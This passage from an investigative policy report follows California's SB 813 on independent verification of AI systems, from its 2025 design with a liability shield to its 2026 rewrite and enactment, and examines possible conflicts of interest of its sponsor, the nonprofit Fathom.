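The staff argued that the shield would weaken the incentive to keep looking for dangers after certification. A company that investigated might even be worse off, since its findings could later help show intent. The staff also expected MROs to compete for developers' business by lowering their standards. The attorney general's power to revoke a designation was the main safeguard against this, but the staff doubted that the office could monitor MROs closely enough to use it.

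Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that the shield was unnecessary because courts can already consider whether a company followed good industry standards. A developer certified by a rigorous MRO would therefore have a strong argument anyway, and the shield would matter most when the MRO's standards were poor. This is probably the best argument against the original text, though without the shield developers would have less of the certainty that was the bill's main benefit to them.

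The California Chamber of Commerce thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague and the attorney general's office was the wrong place for technical judgments. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred to build on existing standards bodies. In all, seven organizations opposed the bill, and its only listed supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals.

The analysis also revealed that Fathom hoped to become an MRO. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations were qualified and that it was one of them. Three of the opposing groups questioned whether anyone except Fathom, the bill's sponsor, could qualify. Fathom was using donated money to promote a law that could have given it official authority and perhaps income from certification fees. Fathom might well have been a capable certifier, since it had developed the idea, but its plan to become one gave it an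 institutional interest in the bill that its ban on corporate donations did not address.

The analysis includes no point-by-point reply from Fathom. McNerney defended the bill as a way to set high standards without burdening developers with "endless red tape", then agreed to substantial amendments. Under these, certification would create only a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. The presumption would cover only developers, so the company in the self-driving example would lose its protection.

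Another amendment would have required the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules under which MROs reported their donors and their income from certification. If Fathom had become an MRO under this version, it would have had to tell the state who funded it. The amendment did not specify whether the public would see the names.

#### The stall in Appropriations

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 10–0 and sent it to the Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of legislation. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), that committee's staff warned of "unknown, potentially significant" costs for the state Justice Department, which the attorney general runs, and possible costs for the courts.

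The committee announced its decisions on a large group of costly bills on 23 May. It passed SB 7, McNerney's bill on AI in the workplace, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Committee Suspense File Hearing* (2025). SB 813 did not leave the committee in 2025. The committee usually gives no reasons, so it is unclear whether cost, the remaining legal protection or the breadth of the opposition held the bill back. FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813*, shows that the committee approved it 5–2 on 22 January 2026. By then the bill concerned independent verification organizations instead of MROs. The full Senate passed it 31–7 five days later, a week before the second Ashby Workshops began.

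## 2026: SB 813 is rewritten and becomes law

State Senator Jerry McNerney amended SB 813 on 5 January 2026, replacing most of its 2025 design. The amendments removed the multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) and the attorney general's power to choose them. Instead, a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission would designate independent verification organizations (IVOs). According to the Senate's floor analysis, IVOs would still certify AI models and applications and decertify any that fell short.

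The rewrite also dropped the rebuttable presumption of due care for certified developers. The floor analysis does not list it among the January provisions, although a cost estimate left over from 2025 still mentions it. Without the presumption, a developer had less reason to pay for a voluntary certificate. TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

Fathom argued that similar systems had worked elsewhere, citing federal cybersecurity frameworks, the LEED rating system for green buildings and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules. The accounting comparison is weak because federal regulators require listed companies to follow the board's rules and hire auditors. LEED is closer to SB 813, since most building owners choose it because tenants and investors value the label. An AI certificate would need similar demand from customers.

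Nine organizations opposed the January text, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and the Children's Advocacy Institute. The only listed supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals. The Senate still passed the bill 31–7 on 27 January.

### The Assembly removes the commission

By June, the proposed commission was to have seven members and write two sets of standards. Ordinary AI auditors would check systems against a legal minimum, while IVOs would judge whether a system went well beyond it. In an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, the Assembly privacy committee's staff called IVOs "effectively super-auditors".

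The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for fields as different as healthcare, finance and transportation. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal process for making regulations, which includes public comment. McNerney agreed to amendments that gave legislative leaders two of the appointments. Another amendment made an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

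Later amendments removed both the commission and the two tiers and gave the work to the state's existing Government Operations Agency, according to CalMatters' digests of the bill's versions. The digests do not explain the change, but it addressed the Chamber's objection to a small commission.

The Assembly passed this version, and the Senate accepted the changes 37–0 on 30 August, according to the bill history on GovBuddy, a legislative tracking site that also has the enacted text. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September.

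### The law beside the 2025 bill

| | Spring 2025 bill | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates verifiers | Attorney general | Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers take part? | No | No |
| What verifiers do | Certify products under their own plans | Assess risks; the law creates no product certificate |
| Effect in court | Affirmative defense, later cut to a rebuttable presumption of due care | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
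| Independence rules | Attorney general judges independence from industry; later amendment adds reporting of donors and fees | Clients may pay market rates but may not control the verifier or tie payment to the result |

Fathom gained official recognition for its main idea. California must now decide what makes an AI verifier competent and independent, and the term "independent verification organization" is in the state's Government Code. In exchange, Fathom gave up most of the power verifiers would have had. Verifiers cannot issue a certificate with legal force, and the state, not the verifiers, publishes the criteria for the role.

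The court provision is especially modest. It lets a jury hear that a company had its system audited, but courts could probably have allowed that already, as the plaintiffs' lawyers argued in 2025. The provision covers any audit done to a standard identified under the law, so a developer does not need an IVO to benefit. Fathom promises on its website that products that pass will receive either a presumption of compliance or "evidentiary support in litigation", and California enacted a weak form of the second.

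In its original proposal, Fathom wanted states to license only bodies "sufficiently independent from industry". The law lets the company being assessed pay the verifier and, because participation is voluntary, choose which one to hire. Verifiers may therefore still compete by being lenient, as Senate staff warned in 2025. The agency must write procedures for suspending verifiers over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor security, but it can use them only if it has enough staff. The loss of the liability shield somewhat reduces the risk of lenient audits, since developers now gain less from them.

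Each IVO must also report every year to the agency and the Legislature on changes in its funding that bear on its independence. If Fathom became an IVO, the state might learn something about its donors from these reports. The requirement is narrower than the 2025 amendment, which would have required MROs to identify their donors.

The law gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its application requirements and criteria. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, moved the deadline forward to 1 May 2027. The agency does not have to designate any IVOs by either date.

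### Supporters and opponents at the end

By July the bill had more supporters. The Assembly analysis lists ten supporting organizations, including Children Now, Oakland Privacy, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, and the Little Hoover Commission, a state watchdog. Meridian Governance, Fathom's lobbying entity, registered its support separately from Fathom. The registration shows that Meridian was active on the bill in 2026, but not how much it spent.

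The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the plaintiffs' lawyers no longer appeared among the opponents, probably because the liability shield was gone. TechNet and a Los Angeles-area business association opposed the bill outright, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless McNerney amended it further.

OpenAI announced support for SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The company also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars anyone not on the register from doing the audits the law covers.

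Anthropic wants stricter rules than SB 813 contains. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly analysis, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of the most powerful models and for the government to have the power to block the release of unsafe ones. Anthropic's accompanying policy framework suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on the developers they assess. SB 813 requires no testing and lets developers pay their evaluators. The Assembly analysis records no Anthropic position on the bill.

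The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, and that companies could face conflicting rules. A search found no direct reply from Fathom or McNerney. The law partly addresses this objection by requiring the agency to follow existing audit standards and accept audits done for similar requirements, but only "to the extent practicable".

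### Other states and the move toward mandatory checks

Fathom's model has advanced less in other states. In April, Fathom (2026) celebrated Virginia as the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation. The Virginia law, SB 384/HB 797, passed 84–14 and 40–0, but it only directs a legislative commission to study the idea. Fathom also points to Ohio, where HB 628 was still a proposal when TechNet cited it last summer. TechNet also mentioned a related pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5, though Fathom does not claim that program on its website.

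Illinois went further with a law, signed by Governor JB Pritzker in July, that requires large developers of frontier models to undergo independent audits every year, StateScoop reports. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would make such developers hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* presents the draft and recent proposals from AI companies as convergence on its approach. All of them involve outside checks, and the draft uses Fathom's term. But companies "opt in" under the model Fathom describes in the same article, whereas the draft would make verification mandatory for large developers.

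California is considering mandatory checks too. In a September order, Newsom asked for advice on placing IVOs inside frontier laboratories, having them verify companies' safety reports, and having them test a "kill switch" that could shut down a model. The state published the resulting 85-page report on 18 November.

*With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that McNerney has since proposed making safety evaluations mandatory. Newsom said on 1 December that he would issue another order the following week so that agencies could prepare for AI laws before they pass. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to write independent verification into law, so the policy is likely to continue after Newsom leaves office.

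### Did Fathom's money shape the law?

Fathom's $1 million grant to the Carnegie Endowment in 2024 has drawn most of the suspicion. Carnegie's president, Tino Cuéllar, was one of three leaders of the expert group that Newsom convened that September. The others were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group's final report, in June 2025, supported third-party assessment of AI. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as carrying out one of the group's main recommendations. Fathom also lists Cuéllar among its guests at both Ashby Workshops.

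Fathom funded an institution whose leader was advising the governor on the subject of Fathom's future bill, but these facts do not show that the grant affected the advice. The grant went to Carnegie's AI program, and Cuéllar was one of three leaders of the governor's advisory group. Outside testing was also a common idea before Fathom's public launch. Anthropic argued for it in March 2024, four months before the launch, and in 2025 other California legislators proposed independent audits in at least five bills. McNerney published SB 813 three months before the group's final report, so the report helped justify the bill but was not its origin.

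Better evidence would be the grant agreement, its exact date, and whether Cuéllar told the governor's office about the money.

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Hickl and S. Craig Watkins, who all signed the 2025 scholars' letter for the bill, were on Fathom's list of affiliates by June 2026. Fathom does not say when they became affiliates or whether it pays them. Bengio had publicly supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, so there is little reason to think Fathom bought his opinion. The ties matter more for how readers weighed the letter, since several of its 21 signers were less independent of the bill's sponsor than they appeared.

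The most direct overlap involves Gillian Hadfield, who became a senior adviser to Fathom in 2025. On 23 September 2026 Newsom named Hadfield as one of four experts to advise on the order about putting IVOs inside laboratories. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists Hadfield's posts at Johns Hopkins University and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center, but not the connection to Fathom. When the state's report came out in November, Fathom (2026) announced that the report reflected its recommendations. The report is weaker as an outside endorsement because one of the four advisers was affiliated with Fathom. Hadfield was an obvious choice on expertise alone, and mentioning the affiliation would have been a simple remedy.

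None of these people appears to have commented publicly on the ties.

Fathom could pay for staff, conferences and two years of work on the bill, but it could not keep the liability shield, the private certifiers or the commission. Opponents without Fathom's stake in the bill won most of those arguments, which is evidence against the idea that Fathom simply bought the policy. Its money probably had more effect on which proposal legislators considered than on what the final law said. Many groups wanted AI audits, and the Assembly's staff thought earlier bills had failed mainly because nobody had settled who was qualified to do them. Fathom proposed an answer and had the resources to promote it.

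It may also have helped supporters make their case. The Omidyar Network's letter to the committee describes a system in which the state sets outcomes for "safety, privacy, security, and accuracy" and accredited experts verify them. The wording is very close to that on Fathom's website. Bill sponsors often give supporters sample language, so the resemblance suggests coordination, but it is not evidence that Omidyar funds Fathom.

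### Fathom's stake in the market for verification

Fathom is a charity with no shareholders, but it could gain income, staff and influence from a larger market for AI verification. In 2025 it told legislators that it was qualified to be an MRO. The enacted law allows nonprofits to become IVOs, but only if they carry out audits. Fathom does not appear to have announced whether it will apply.

A more likely route is to serve the companies that do the verifying. Fathom says it is working with evaluation providers and "demand-side organizations", meaning potential buyers, to build the system's capacity. Fathom's *Partnerships* lists several groups that could benefit. Eticas and BABL AI audit AI systems, Humane Intelligence and Transluce evaluate them, and Armilla AI sells AI insurance and testing. AVERI, another partner, promotes independent audits of the most powerful systems. Eticas also registered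 its support for the bill.

Fathom does not disclose whether it gives money to these partners or receives money from them. The staff in charge of "AI Assurance Provider Services" and "Member Services" may work with the partners, but a search found no information on who the members are or whether they pay. The partners may be the members, or the program may not have begun.

If auditing firms pay Fathom, it would be acting partly as their trade association while advising governments on how much auditing to require. This conflict of interest would grow if California made verification mandatory, because the firms would have guaranteed customers. Fathom could reduce the conflict by publishing its members and fees. If it doesn't, its tax returns for 2025 and 2026 should help clarify its funding, since Form 990 lists membership dues and service income separately.
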